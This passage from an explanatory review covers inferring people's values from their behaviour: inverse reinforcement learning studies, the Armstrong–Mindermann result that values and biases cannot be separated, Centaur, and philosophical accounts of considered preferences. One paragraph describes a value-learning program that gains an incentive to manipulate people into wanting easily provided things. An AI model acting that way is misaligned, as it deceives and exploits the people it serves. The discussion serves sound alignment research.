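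Xue and colleagues also want the robot to outperform its teachers, so they need some indication of what better play would look like, which they get by measuring how reward falls as play gets worse. For each strategy, they train an initial reward function and policy on the recordings, then replace more and more of the policy's actions with random ones and fit a smooth curve to the resulting loss of reward. They then train R₀ and the strategy-specific rewards together to follow these curves. A penalty on large strategy-specific rewards pushes whatever the strategies have in common into R₀, and another term keeps the strategies distinguishable.

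They tested this mainly on simulated robots with a known task reward, using demonstrations generated by partly trained policies. On a hopping robot, the learned task reward had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.55 for the 2020 method. A policy trained on it scored 1,692, while the demonstrations averaged 1,393 and a behavioural clone of the merged demonstrations scored 1,102.

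In a smaller test with human demonstrations, experimenters used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot arm and move a kettle, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. A perfect score would be zero. The policy trained on the task reward scored −106, and the two sets of demonstrations scored −123 and −174. The clones did far worse, at −468 and −529. Xue and colleagues told the program which strategy each demonstration used. Most tests had only two strategies, and one had three.

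This approach works only if players have a common goal and no common bias. In the three-action game, averaging the traders' and hunters' fitted rewards gives 0.80 each for trading and hunting and 1.39 for gambling. The approach would wrongly identify gambling as the common goal and treat trading and hunting as personal tastes. Adding random actions wouldn't expose the mistake, because players would gamble less often, and the method treats any behaviour that random actions make less frequent as part of good play.

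*Learning From Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that gives each expert a reward with several components and penalises differences between experts. A separate network estimates the preferences behind unlabelled recordings.

### Five motives in World of Warcraft

*Beyond Winning and Losing* (Wang, Sun and Zheng, 2018) tried inverse reinforcement learning on World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game without a known goal, where people may fight monsters, compete with one another or mostly socialise. The data cover more than 70,000 players on one server over three years. Every ten minutes, the data record each player's location and facts such as their level and guild (a lasting group of players). The action to explain is whether a player stays in the current zone of the game world or moves to a particular other zone.

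Wang and colleagues took their list of motives from a survey of about 30,000 online players by the researcher Nick Yee. Yee had found ten kinds of motive, and they constructed measures for five of them:

| Motive | What the program measures | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of gaining levels, relative to the average | 0.40 |
| Relationship | Time in the current guild | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Recent visits to zones that involve teamwork | 0.16 |
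| Escapism | Length of the session and days played in a row | 0.12 |
| Competition | Visits to places for fighting other players | 0.10 |

The fitting starts with a separate network for each motive, which estimates how much of that reward a player could collect after each possible move. A second program then combines the five estimates using non-negative weights. Whenever another move would have scored higher than the one the player made, the program counts the difference as an error, and it chooses the weights that minimise the total error. This method assumes that players do what is best for them. It allows for exceptions but doesn't explain why they happen.

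The fitted reward predicted 56.5% of players' moves. A reward based on advancement alone predicted 45.9%, so the other motives add information. A classifier trained to imitate the players directly predicted only 31.0%, but that comparison is not very fair to imitation, because the classifier was a support vector machine, which is older and simpler than the networks behind the reward model. Wang and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of always predicting that the player stays put.

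The weights are harder to trust than the predictions. Wang and colleagues interpret them as shares of the players' total motivation, with advancement making up 40%. But one measure is a relative speed, another is a number of visits and a third is a length of time, and Wang and colleagues don't describe putting these on a common scale. If the program measured guild membership in weeks instead of days, the weight on guild membership would have to change even though the players hadn't. When Wang and colleagues made small random changes to the weights, accuracy fell only to 52.5%, so somewhat different weights predict nearly as well.

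Some of the differences between groups also follow almost directly from how the program measures values. Guild members value relationships more than other players do, but the program measures relationship by time spent in a guild. Other findings are less circular. For example, priests, whose spells mostly help teammates, also give more weight to relationships.

The weights also changed over time. The weight on advancement rose sharply when an expansion raised the maximum level from 70 to 80 in November 2008. Wang and colleagues describe this as a change in motivation, but players at level 70 may have wanted to advance all along and had no levels left to gain. A reward function that captured what players valued should stay the same when only their opportunities change.

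Wang and colleagues checked their results against recorded moves, earlier studies of the game and common knowledge about it. They did not ask the 70,000 players what they valued, and Yee's survey was a separate project. Some people spent hundreds of hours on solo quests without levelling up quickly. They may have enjoyed the quests, or they may not have known a faster way to level up. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble distinguishing these explanations because it assumes optimal play, and they hoped to deal with this later by taking players' skill into account.

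### Sharing onions

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that let the researchers control what players could do for each other. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 identifying as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen. Each makes soup from three onions and scores 10 points for every soup delivered within a minute. The left cook has onions close to the stove, while the right cook has to walk much further. The left cook can put an onion on a bridge between the two halves, which helps the other cook but takes time away from making soup.

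Participants played on the left in the first and third rounds and on the right in the second. The other cook was always a computer program, though participants weren't told this. When it was on the right, it called for help with an exclamation mark each time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second round, the program shared onions with a random half of the participants and never shared with the rest.

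In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per delivered soup and White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so individuals within each group varied much more than the two averages did. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants. Oliveira and colleagues say that how gender and political leaning influence sharing may deserve study.

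Participants who had received onions in the second round shared "two times more" per soup in the third round than in the first, according to the paper. Those who had received no help hardly changed how much they shared. The difference between the Latino and White groups was statistically significant only in the first round.

Oliveira and colleagues used the first round to infer rewards. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short pieces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. The onion went to the bridge in 476 pieces, or 16%. They used a maximum-entropy method in which a neural network computes the reward from 18 numbers, such as the cook's position and whether the other cook has an onion. The program trains an agent on the current reward, compares the situations it visits with those the people visited, and adjusts the network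 to reduce the difference.

They fitted one reward function to each group, and two more to the recordings in which players always shared or never did. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 in the White group's. The first number is more than three times the second, but the Latino participants shared only about 1.7 times as much, so the numbers don't directly measure generosity. Each number also describes a whole group, so, like a pooled clone, it may not fit any individual player.

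The reward functions also have no input for whether the other cook has helped before. They can represent a general preference for the other cook having onions, but not a preference for returning favours, which had the clearest effect in the experiment.

Oliveira and colleagues argue that an inferred reward, unlike a copy of each group's behaviour, can carry over to new tasks. In the first of two tests, they changed the kitchen in six ways, making it easier or harder to share, and applied the reward functions without further training. In every layout, the Latino group's reward function assigned sharing a higher value, relative to cooking, than the White group's did. This shows that the ranking of the two reward functions is stable, but no people played the new layouts, so the test doesn't show that the ranking predicts what people would do.

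The second step used a different game. One agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer agent with 2. Both have expenses in each of 100 steps and receive occasional pay, with more going to the richer agent. At every step, the richer agent can keep its money or give one unit away. The researchers decided by hand that "other agent has onion" should become "other agent has the resource", kept the values of 0.27 and 0.08, and added a penalty for running out of money. The agent with the Latino group's values gave more often, as expected from an agent with a larger reward for the other having money. Again, no people played the game. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing it on people, and say that if people behave differently, the agent is misaligned with their culture.

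The researchers didn't ask participants what they valued either. They list as a limitation that they measured only behaviour, not what people believed or intended towards the other cook. Someone who never put an onion on the bridge might have cared only about their own score, missed the exclamation mark in a hectic minute of cooking, or guessed that the other cook was a computer that wouldn't benefit from kindness.

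## Why behaviour cannot separate values from biases

One trader in the three-action game trades in 50% of rounds, gambles in 40% and hunts in 10%. According to the game's description, this player wants only to trade. A developer who has only the record could explain it in at least two ways. The player may want to trade but keep giving in to temptation, or may value gambling almost as much as trading and like to alternate. If the developer hid the gambling button, a tempted player might be grateful, but one who enjoys gambling would probably complain.

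Both explanations fit the record exactly. To see this, add a term to the exponential choice rule. Each action a now has a worth to the player, r(a), and a pull, b(a), which makes the player choose it more often without making it worth any more:

π(a) ∝ e^(c·r(a) + b(a))

Let trading be worth 1 and hunting 0, with no pull towards either, and set c to 1.61. The rule then gives 50% trading, 10% hunting and 40% gambling whenever

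1.61 × r(gamble) + b(gamble) = 1.39

The record determines this sum, but not how much of it is worth and how much is pull. The table shows four possible splits. For each, it gives what the player gets per round while gambling is available, and after a developer removes it and the player keeps trading and hunting in the same five-to-one ratio.

| Worth of gambling | Pull towards gambling | Player's reward with gambling | Player's reward without gambling |
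|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.86 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 2 | −1.83 | 1.30 | 0.83 |

All four players have the same record, but removing gambling helps the players in the top two rows a great deal, makes almost no difference to the one in the third, and spoils the game for the one in the bottom row, who loves gambling but holds back from it.

### Every reward function fits

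Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the problem in general. They write a person's policy as π = p(R), where the planner p turns the reward function R into behaviour. A planner and reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce that person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which is far more information than any developer could collect.

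Even so, every possible reward function is compatible with the person. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the person's policy regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, and go on to describe three especially simple pairs. Here they are for the chess beginner who pushes the pawn to g6 and loses a rook:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
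| Makes the beginner's moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The beginner wants nothing and plays by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move the beginner makes, 0 for others | The beginner wanted exactly this move, lost rook included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move the beginner makes, 0 for others | The beginner hates this move and always does what they hate most |

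Nobody would believe that any of these pairs of values and biases describes a real beginner, but each pair correctly predicts every move the beginner will ever make, so no further game can refute it. In this respect the problem is worse than ordinary scientific uncertainty, because a wrong theory of the weather, for example, will eventually predict sunshine on a wet day.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage as regret, the gap between what a policy earns on the true reward function and the most that any policy could earn. They use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a developer chooses for an agent meant to serve the person, some reward function gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

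A game with two actions shows where the half comes from. If each action is worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret in one round is 2, when the agent picks an action worth −1 and the other was worth 1. Tossing a coin is the safest policy because its average reward in that case is 0, so its regret is 1. Any other policy favours one action and has a higher regret if that action is the bad one. With three actions, the safest policy is to choose each with equal probability, and its regret can reach 4/3.

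The bound describes the worst case but not how likely it is. A developer who believes that people mostly do what they value can expect to do much better, but that belief is about the planner and can't be learned from the record.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, is not enough to separate values from biases. They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

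Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to a program for the simplest pair that fits the person gives a program for the person's policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. For example, "give 1 to the action this policy takes and 0 to the others" produces the reward function in the middle row. So the program for each of these absurd pairs is at most a few instructions longer than the program for the simplest pair that fits.

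The same method produces a pair with the reward reversed. Define −p as a planner that flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. If it receives −R, the two flips cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose the sensible account of a chess player is that they want to win and sometimes overlook a diagonal. The same moves fit a reversed account, in which the player wants to lose, plans moves that work against whatever they aim for, and overlooks the same diagonals. Written as formulas, the two accounts differ in length by little more than two minus signs, but a developer who acted on the reversed one would help the player lose.

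These results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a language could be designed to write the true pair as the single symbol 0 and make every other pair extremely long. They therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign or finding the largest of several numbers take little code. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but anyone designing a language to make the true pair short would already have to know that pair.

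A more serious objection is that "a few instructions" can make a large difference to probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the true pair were the simplest and the absurd pairs were 20 bits longer, the true pair would be about a million times as probable as any one of them. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the absurd pairs are close to the minimum length.

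Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the sensible pair is probably well above the minimum, because it has to include the strength of each bias, which can't be inferred from the policy alone. Their example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to specify how much of each price was due to anchoring.

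This part is a conjecture supported by examples, and it is the weakest step in the argument. If the brain kept values and planning in separate parts, the shortest description of a person's behaviour might separate the two correctly, but it might not, and better predictions wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Several repairs also fail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, since it runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't exclude it either, because the reward function paired with it is zero everywhere. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would still allow one absurd pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

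### How people read one another

People routinely judge one another's aims, as a chess teacher does when a beginner loses a rook, and their judgements often agree. If behaviour can't separate values from biases, how do people make these judgements?

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A chess teacher who assumes that beginners want to win can make sense of the lost rook after a single game.

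This reply explains people's success without weakening the theorem, but it makes the result less alarming for developers, who don't need to solve the problem from scratch if they can give a program the assumptions people already share. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) takes this approach. It accepts that nothing useful can be inferred from behaviour alone, but argues that the necessary assumptions can be much weaker than perfect rationality. The analyst fixes some features of the decision-maker and learns the rest from the data.

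In the equation for the trader, a developer who fixes the worth of gambling at 0 will calculate a pull of 1.39 from the record, while one who fixes the pull at 0 will calculate a worth of 0.86. Nothing in the data justifies choosing one result over the other.

People also don't share all their assumptions about behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So although people will agree about the lost rook, they may well disagree about someone who gambles in two rounds out of five.

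Another reply is that we could look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only one hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that Bob will probably lose. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her reward functions in the two cases are opposites.

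If we could read the procedure Alice followed, we might find a step that estimates her chances of winning from the cards and a rule to call when those chances are above 50%. That would suggest that she wants the money. If the step instead estimated her chances from Bob's manner, and the rule was to call when they were below 50%, that would suggest the opposite. However, the steps in a brain aren't labelled, so someone would have to establish what each part represents.

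We could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would separate her values from her biases in practice, but only because we already assume much about people. Without those assumptions, someone who always folds winning hands might want to lose, or might be confused about the rules.

### What more situations and more players can settle

Watching Alice play another hand does reduce one kind of ambiguity. Even if we know exactly how players plan, different reward functions can explain the same choices, and data from other situations or players can rule some of them out.

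Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is enough. They assume that every player, or "expert", seeks reward but also varies their choices to a known degree λ, which leads to the exponential choice rule. Given one expert's policy, the possible reward functions are

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

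Here T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from situation s to situation s′, the sum runs over every s′, and γ again discounts later rounds. The number v(s) can take any value for each situation, so one expert's behaviour in a game with 1,000 situations leaves 1,000 numbers undetermined.

Observing a second expert who discounts the future differently can help explain a choice, as an invented example shows. Players at a fork choose between a forest path and a river path, each leading to a different town in the next round. An impatient player, with γ = 0.5, takes the forest path 62% of the time, which could mean they like the forest itself or prefer the town beyond it. A patient player with the same tastes and γ = 0.9 takes the forest path 71% of the time. If the players liked only the forest itself, patience would make no difference, so they must prefer the town.

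Two experts who share a reward function give two versions of the formula, and setting them equal produces a system of linear equations. The solution is unique, apart from a constant added to every reward, exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of situations. This requires the experts to differ in patience or to play games in which actions have different effects. A developer who knows how the games work and how patient the players are can check the rank before collecting any data.

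Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to fully recover the reward function if part of the game, such as the weather, changes regardless of what players do. A player's love of sunshine may never affect their choices if they can't change the weather. This is often harmless, since an agent that can't change the weather either doesn't need to know about that preference. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a partly recovered reward function is enough to train an optimal agent for a new game.

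All of this relies on knowing the planner. The term λ ln π(a | s) converts choices into values, so it also converts any bias in those choices into values. For the traders of the three-action game, with λ set to 1, it places gambling 1.39 above hunting, just as the fitted reward function did. Another thousand traders would give the same number, and so would a version of the game with fishing added, if the pull stayed the same. The developer would get the same answer across players and games and become increasingly confident in it.

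Changing a feature of the game that may be biasing players is more informative, but the result still needs interpreting. Suppose the gambling button normally flashes, and gambling falls from 40% of rounds to 10% when a developer turns the flashing off. This measures the effect of the flashing, but not whether that effect is a bias. If it is, the 10% is closer to what players want. But some people enjoy flashing lights, and for them the developer has made gambling less fun.

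Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about manipulation. Advertising may make people buy a product, and a naive program would conclude that they really like it. A program that gives this conclusion even a small probability may also have an incentive to manipulate people. If it can make someone want something very easy to provide, the potential reward may be large enough to outweigh the low probability that the new want is a real preference.

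A player's beliefs are also unknown. A player might gamble because they overestimate their odds of winning, not because they like gambling or lack self-control. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far behaviour determines an agent's internal model of the world, and what the remaining uncertainty implies for its actions in new conditions.

### Assuming a bias, or learning one

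One practical response is to write a specific bias into the planner, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did in papers from 2015 and 2016. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this work used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting.

Hyperbolic discounting means that a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Suppose a player values the dice table at 4 and the market at 7, and divides each value by one plus the number of rounds it takes to reach that place. The market is five rounds away, and the dice table is on the road to it, three rounds away.

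| Player's position | Dice table | Market | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4/4 = 1.00 | 7/6 = 1.17 | Set off for the market |
| At the dice table | 4/1 = 4.00 | 7/3 = 2.33 | Stop and play |

A program that assumes players discount by the same factor each round can't explain this change of mind, because under that rule a player's preference between the two options never reverses. It has to treat the stop as a random slip. If the player stops every evening, slips become a poor explanation, and the program will infer that the dice table is worth more to the player than the market. Evans and colleagues found that repeated errors mislead inference in this way when a program assumes people are rational apart from random noise.

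A program with hyperbolic discounting built in can recover the values 4 and 7 up to scale, and would recommend a road that avoids the dice table. It still depends on the normative assumption that discounting belongs to the planner and not to the player's values. Someone who thinks enjoying the moment is part of a good life might reject that assumption.

#### When the assumed planner is wrong

Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that assuming the wrong planner almost always leads to a wrong reward function, according to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). The exponential choice rule, for example, leads to the right optimal behaviour in the long run only if people take the best action most often. The traders in the three-action game meet this condition because they trade more often than they gamble, but they would fail it if they gambled in more than 45% of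 rounds.

Schwarzer and colleagues also describe a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues that, in games with continuous actions such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This is again a worst case, and the result doesn't establish how often real recordings come near it.

Sometimes a wrong model of how a person plans can be detected because it fits their behaviour badly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver with limited attention in a simple scene with cones and parked cars. The researchers then tried to explain the driving with a model that had no attention limit. They kept the true penalties for hitting things and fitted extra rewards, along with the driver's randomness and patience, but even the best fit couldn't capture the driver's behaviour.

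This suggests that a developer can catch some false assumptions by checking predictions, but only when the reward function is fairly restricted. The formula in Rolland and colleagues' paper gives a reward function for any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen. A program that can assign a separate reward to every action in every situation could therefore fit the inattentive driver's behaviour perfectly by treating the driver as someone who likes passing close to certain cones.

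#### Learning the bias from known rewards

Another option, proposed by Shah and colleagues in 2019, is to learn the planner from people whose rewards are already known. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, one of the 2019 algorithms trains a network to predict a person's policy from their reward function, using examples in which both are known. Given a new person's policy, it then searches for a reward function from which the network predicts that policy.

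Schwarzer and colleagues skipped the planner and trained a network to go directly from behaviour to reward. They compared the two approaches on Shah and colleagues' test, a set of small grid worlds with six kinds of biased player, each with and without random errors. The direct method recovered nearly all the available reward for every kind of player, and did at least as well as the older algorithm in each case.

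They also tested it on simulated robot arms with deliberately bad demonstrations. In one test, the arm circled a point away from the real goal and sometimes moved at random. The score is 1 if the trained arm reaches the goal and 0 if it ends no closer than it started.

| Training data | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled situations each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
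| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled situations each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward function | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Methods that imitated the demonstrations scored 0 or less. In another test, the demonstrating arm only gestured towards the goal without picking anything up, and the method still scored 0.82 on the harder task. Consistently wrong demonstrations were less of a problem than noisy ones, because a network can learn to undo a consistent error.

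Known rewards provide the information that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacked. They rule out the reversed reading of the chess game, because the training examples show whether the planner seeks or avoids reward. But the method can't distinguish people whose behaviour is identical. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, given enough data and some technical conditions, its answer approaches the average of the reward functions that could have produced the behaviour. If half the training players with the trader's record value gambling at 0 and the other half at 0.86, the method will report 0.43, which is wrong for both groups.

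The new person must also have the same kinds of bias as the people in the training data. Schwarzer and colleagues had simulators that could supply the true reward for any situation. For human players, a developer might use rated chess, where the goal is fairly clear, to learn how people overlook threats. This would probably not reveal much about how the same people behave around a gambling button.

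#### Players who are still learning

Players may also make fewer mistakes as they gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) find that what an observer can infer from someone who is still working out what is best depends heavily on how that person learns.

In one version, the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best action by copying whatever the learner did last, but can't find out how much the other actions are worth. The proof uses a learner who always picks the same action. That action could be worth 1 and the others 0, or all of them could be equally good, and the observer can't tell which from the learner's behaviour.

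In the other version, the learner follows the exponential choice rule, and their estimates of each action's worth become accurate over time. The learner keeps taking worse actions at rates that depend on how bad those actions are, so an observer who knows the rule can recover the whole reward function from how often the learner takes each action.

The three-action game meets neither assumption. A trader who never stops gambling in 40% of rounds keeps losing reward, so copying their last action would mean gambling 40% of the time. The other method would again value gambling nearly as highly as trading. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential rule doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning and leave more realistic learners for future work.

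### Centaur and its critics

The language model Centaur lets us ask whether predicting people's choices much better would help us infer their values. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained it on data from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the responses, using the usual cross-entropy loss. Centaur is therefore a behavioural clone of people in experiments. It also receives each person's earlier choices, which let it adapt to the individual.

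Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average penalty on these participants' choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised models from psychology. A penalty of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the actual response, and 0.56 to 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Part of its advantage may come from adapting to individuals, since each specialised model used the same parameters for everyone.

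Centaur also reproduces the variety in how people choose. In the two-step task, participants pick a spaceship, travel to a planet and look for treasure. Some work out which spaceship leads to the better planet, while others mostly repeat choices that were recently rewarded. Centaur's simulated sessions include both strategies, and mixtures of them, in proportions similar to people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that any move towards simply repeating rewarded choices is suboptimal in this task. Researchers can call that strategy weaker only because they know the aim is to find treasure.

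Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. They say that a psychological explanation should describe a mechanism, and that a mechanism rules out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. A network like Centaur could learn that pattern just as easily if it were in the data, so its success with real data doesn't explain why people behave as they do.

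Binz and colleagues found that the trained model is specific to people. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64% accuracy, but those of an artificial player with similar overall statistics with only 35%. This result does not answer Orr and colleagues' objection, which is about what the same network could have learned from other data. Predicting a person's next choice is also an easier test than generating a whole session. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) evaluates Centaur on both.

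A good predictor can still help researchers find explanations. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments that each used 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and report that theories built this way can generalise to humans.

In an example from Binz and colleagues, participants saw two products, each rated positive or negative by four experts of differing reliability, and chose the one they preferred. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. A formal model of this strategy had a misfit score of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better).

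They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model didn't. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which brought the score down to 71.7. This short, readable formula predicts these choices about as well as Centaur does.

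The formula gives each expert a weight, and the most reliable expert gets the largest. A participant might give that expert more weight than the formula does because they overestimate the expert's reliability, which would be a mistake, or because they share the expert's taste. The weight would be the same in both cases.

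## How considered preferences differ from conduct

Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to decide which wishes should count for someone like the late-night player, who wants one more game at midnight and regrets it the next morning. These methods all rely on facts about the player that a record of play usually lacks.

### Accounts of what a person really wants

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), separated a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person acts on, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

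Suppose a game sells loot boxes, packages with random contents, for $2 each. One player would pay $60 for a rare costume and believes that 1 box in 20 contains it. The box looks like a bargain to this player, because a 1-in-20 chance of the costume is worth about $3. But the real odds are 1 in 200, so the chance is worth only 30 cents. Another player buys a box because opening it is $2 worth of fun. The game records the same purchase for both players, but on Harsanyi's account only the second truly preferred to buy the box.

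The philosopher Richard Brandt applied a similar test to desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeatedly and vividly considering the relevant facts. The late-night player might picture the next morning each time they felt like starting another game. Brandt would count the urge as irrational if it faded after enough repetitions and as rational if it persisted, even if staying up left the player tired.

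Nobody has all the relevant facts, so both accounts depend on what an imaginary version of the player would want. Information can also change a taste without correcting any error. A player who has memorised the solution to every puzzle in an adventure game is better informed than a newcomer, but probably no longer wants to play it.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, set a more modest standard. Their considered choice is what a person would choose after careful thought about the information they could feasibly have had at the time. They write the error in an actual choice as

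ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

where D is the actual choice, D* is the considered one, and X stands for the person's tastes and circumstances. Taking choices at face value amounts to assuming that ε is zero. According to Ludwig and colleagues, ordinary recommender systems assume that it averages zero once the system has accounted for the person and the situation.

A developer who treats a clone as a guide to what players want assumes that players act as they want to. If three players want to play for one, two and three hours an evening but each plays an hour longer, per-player clones would accurately reproduce evenings of two, three and four hours. Limiting everyone to two hours, the average of what they want, would suit only the player who wants two.

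Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether people's choices are already well considered by giving a small random sample more information and suggestions. People who have already reached their considered choice should be less likely to change it. Ludwig and colleagues also report that 47% of people summoned to court for low-level offences in New York City failed to appear. Researchers redesigned the summons form to put the time and place near the top, and failures to appear fell by seven percentage points. Some people had evidently missed court because the form confused them.

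The test is harder to interpret when it includes suggestions, because a player who stops gambling after a pop-up message may have reconsidered or may just be following the suggestion. Ludwig and colleagues themselves warn that people may follow nudges mindlessly.

### Comparing choices across settings

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) compares the choices a person makes in different settings, which avoids the need for imaginary people. Bernheim explains that he and Rangel define welfare directly in terms of choice, not well-being or underlying objectives. Standard economics assumes that people choose the same thing whatever the "ancillary conditions", such as the order in which options appear. Bernheim and Rangel's *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* notes that behavioural economics challenges this assumption.

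Their criterion is that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if, roughly, they never choose y when x is available. Suppose a player can always trade, hunt or gamble, and a developer varies the screen:

| Setting | Player's choice |
|---|---|
| Gambling button doesn't flash | Trade |
| Gambling button flashes | Gamble |
| Screen shows the odds of winning | Trade |

The player never hunts, so trading and gambling both rank above hunting. The criterion doesn't rank trading against gambling, because the player has chosen each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, such rankings are never circular. They also describe it as the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice.

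However, this restraint can leave a developer with very little information about players' preferences. When all three activities are available, every player in the three-action game sometimes trades, sometimes hunts and sometimes gambles. If we treat those rounds as choices between the same options, the criterion ranks no activity above another.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude choices made in a setting if there is evidence that people misunderstand their options in it. If the developer in the example excludes the choices made with the flashing button, trading ranks above gambling. But treating the flashing as a source of error is again an assumption about the planner.

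### Is there an error-free chooser inside?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question whether there is a hidden preference to find. They criticise economists who treat departures from standard rational choice as mistakes and then try to reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. They say these economists implicitly model people as rational agents trapped inside psychological shells. Thoma (2020) calls this a powerful critique of assumptions shared by many recent attempts to measure welfare.

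The flashing button could make gambling more appealing even to a player who knows the odds, has perfect attention and never makes a logical mistake. If it does, there is no false belief or bad inference to correct, so there is no reason to expect that removing errors would reveal one fixed ranking of trading and gambling.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman responded to the critique, and Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Econ within* (2016) that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* also replies to the critique, arguing that purified preferences don't require an inner agent if rationality is structural, meaning that it concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural, which concerns how they reason. For example, the late-night player's wish to be rested conflicts with their wish to keep playing, whether or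 not there is a better reasoner inside them.

This reply explains how a preference can need correction without an inner agent, but it is less helpful in deciding which preference to correct, because the player could resolve the conflict by giving up either wish. The objection is also weaker in simple cases. A beginner who loses a rook has failed by their own standard, and a developer can recognise that without imagining an ideal chooser.

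A developer who wanted to apply any of these accounts to players would need to learn more about them:

| Account | Evidence needed beyond an ordinary record of play |
|---|---|
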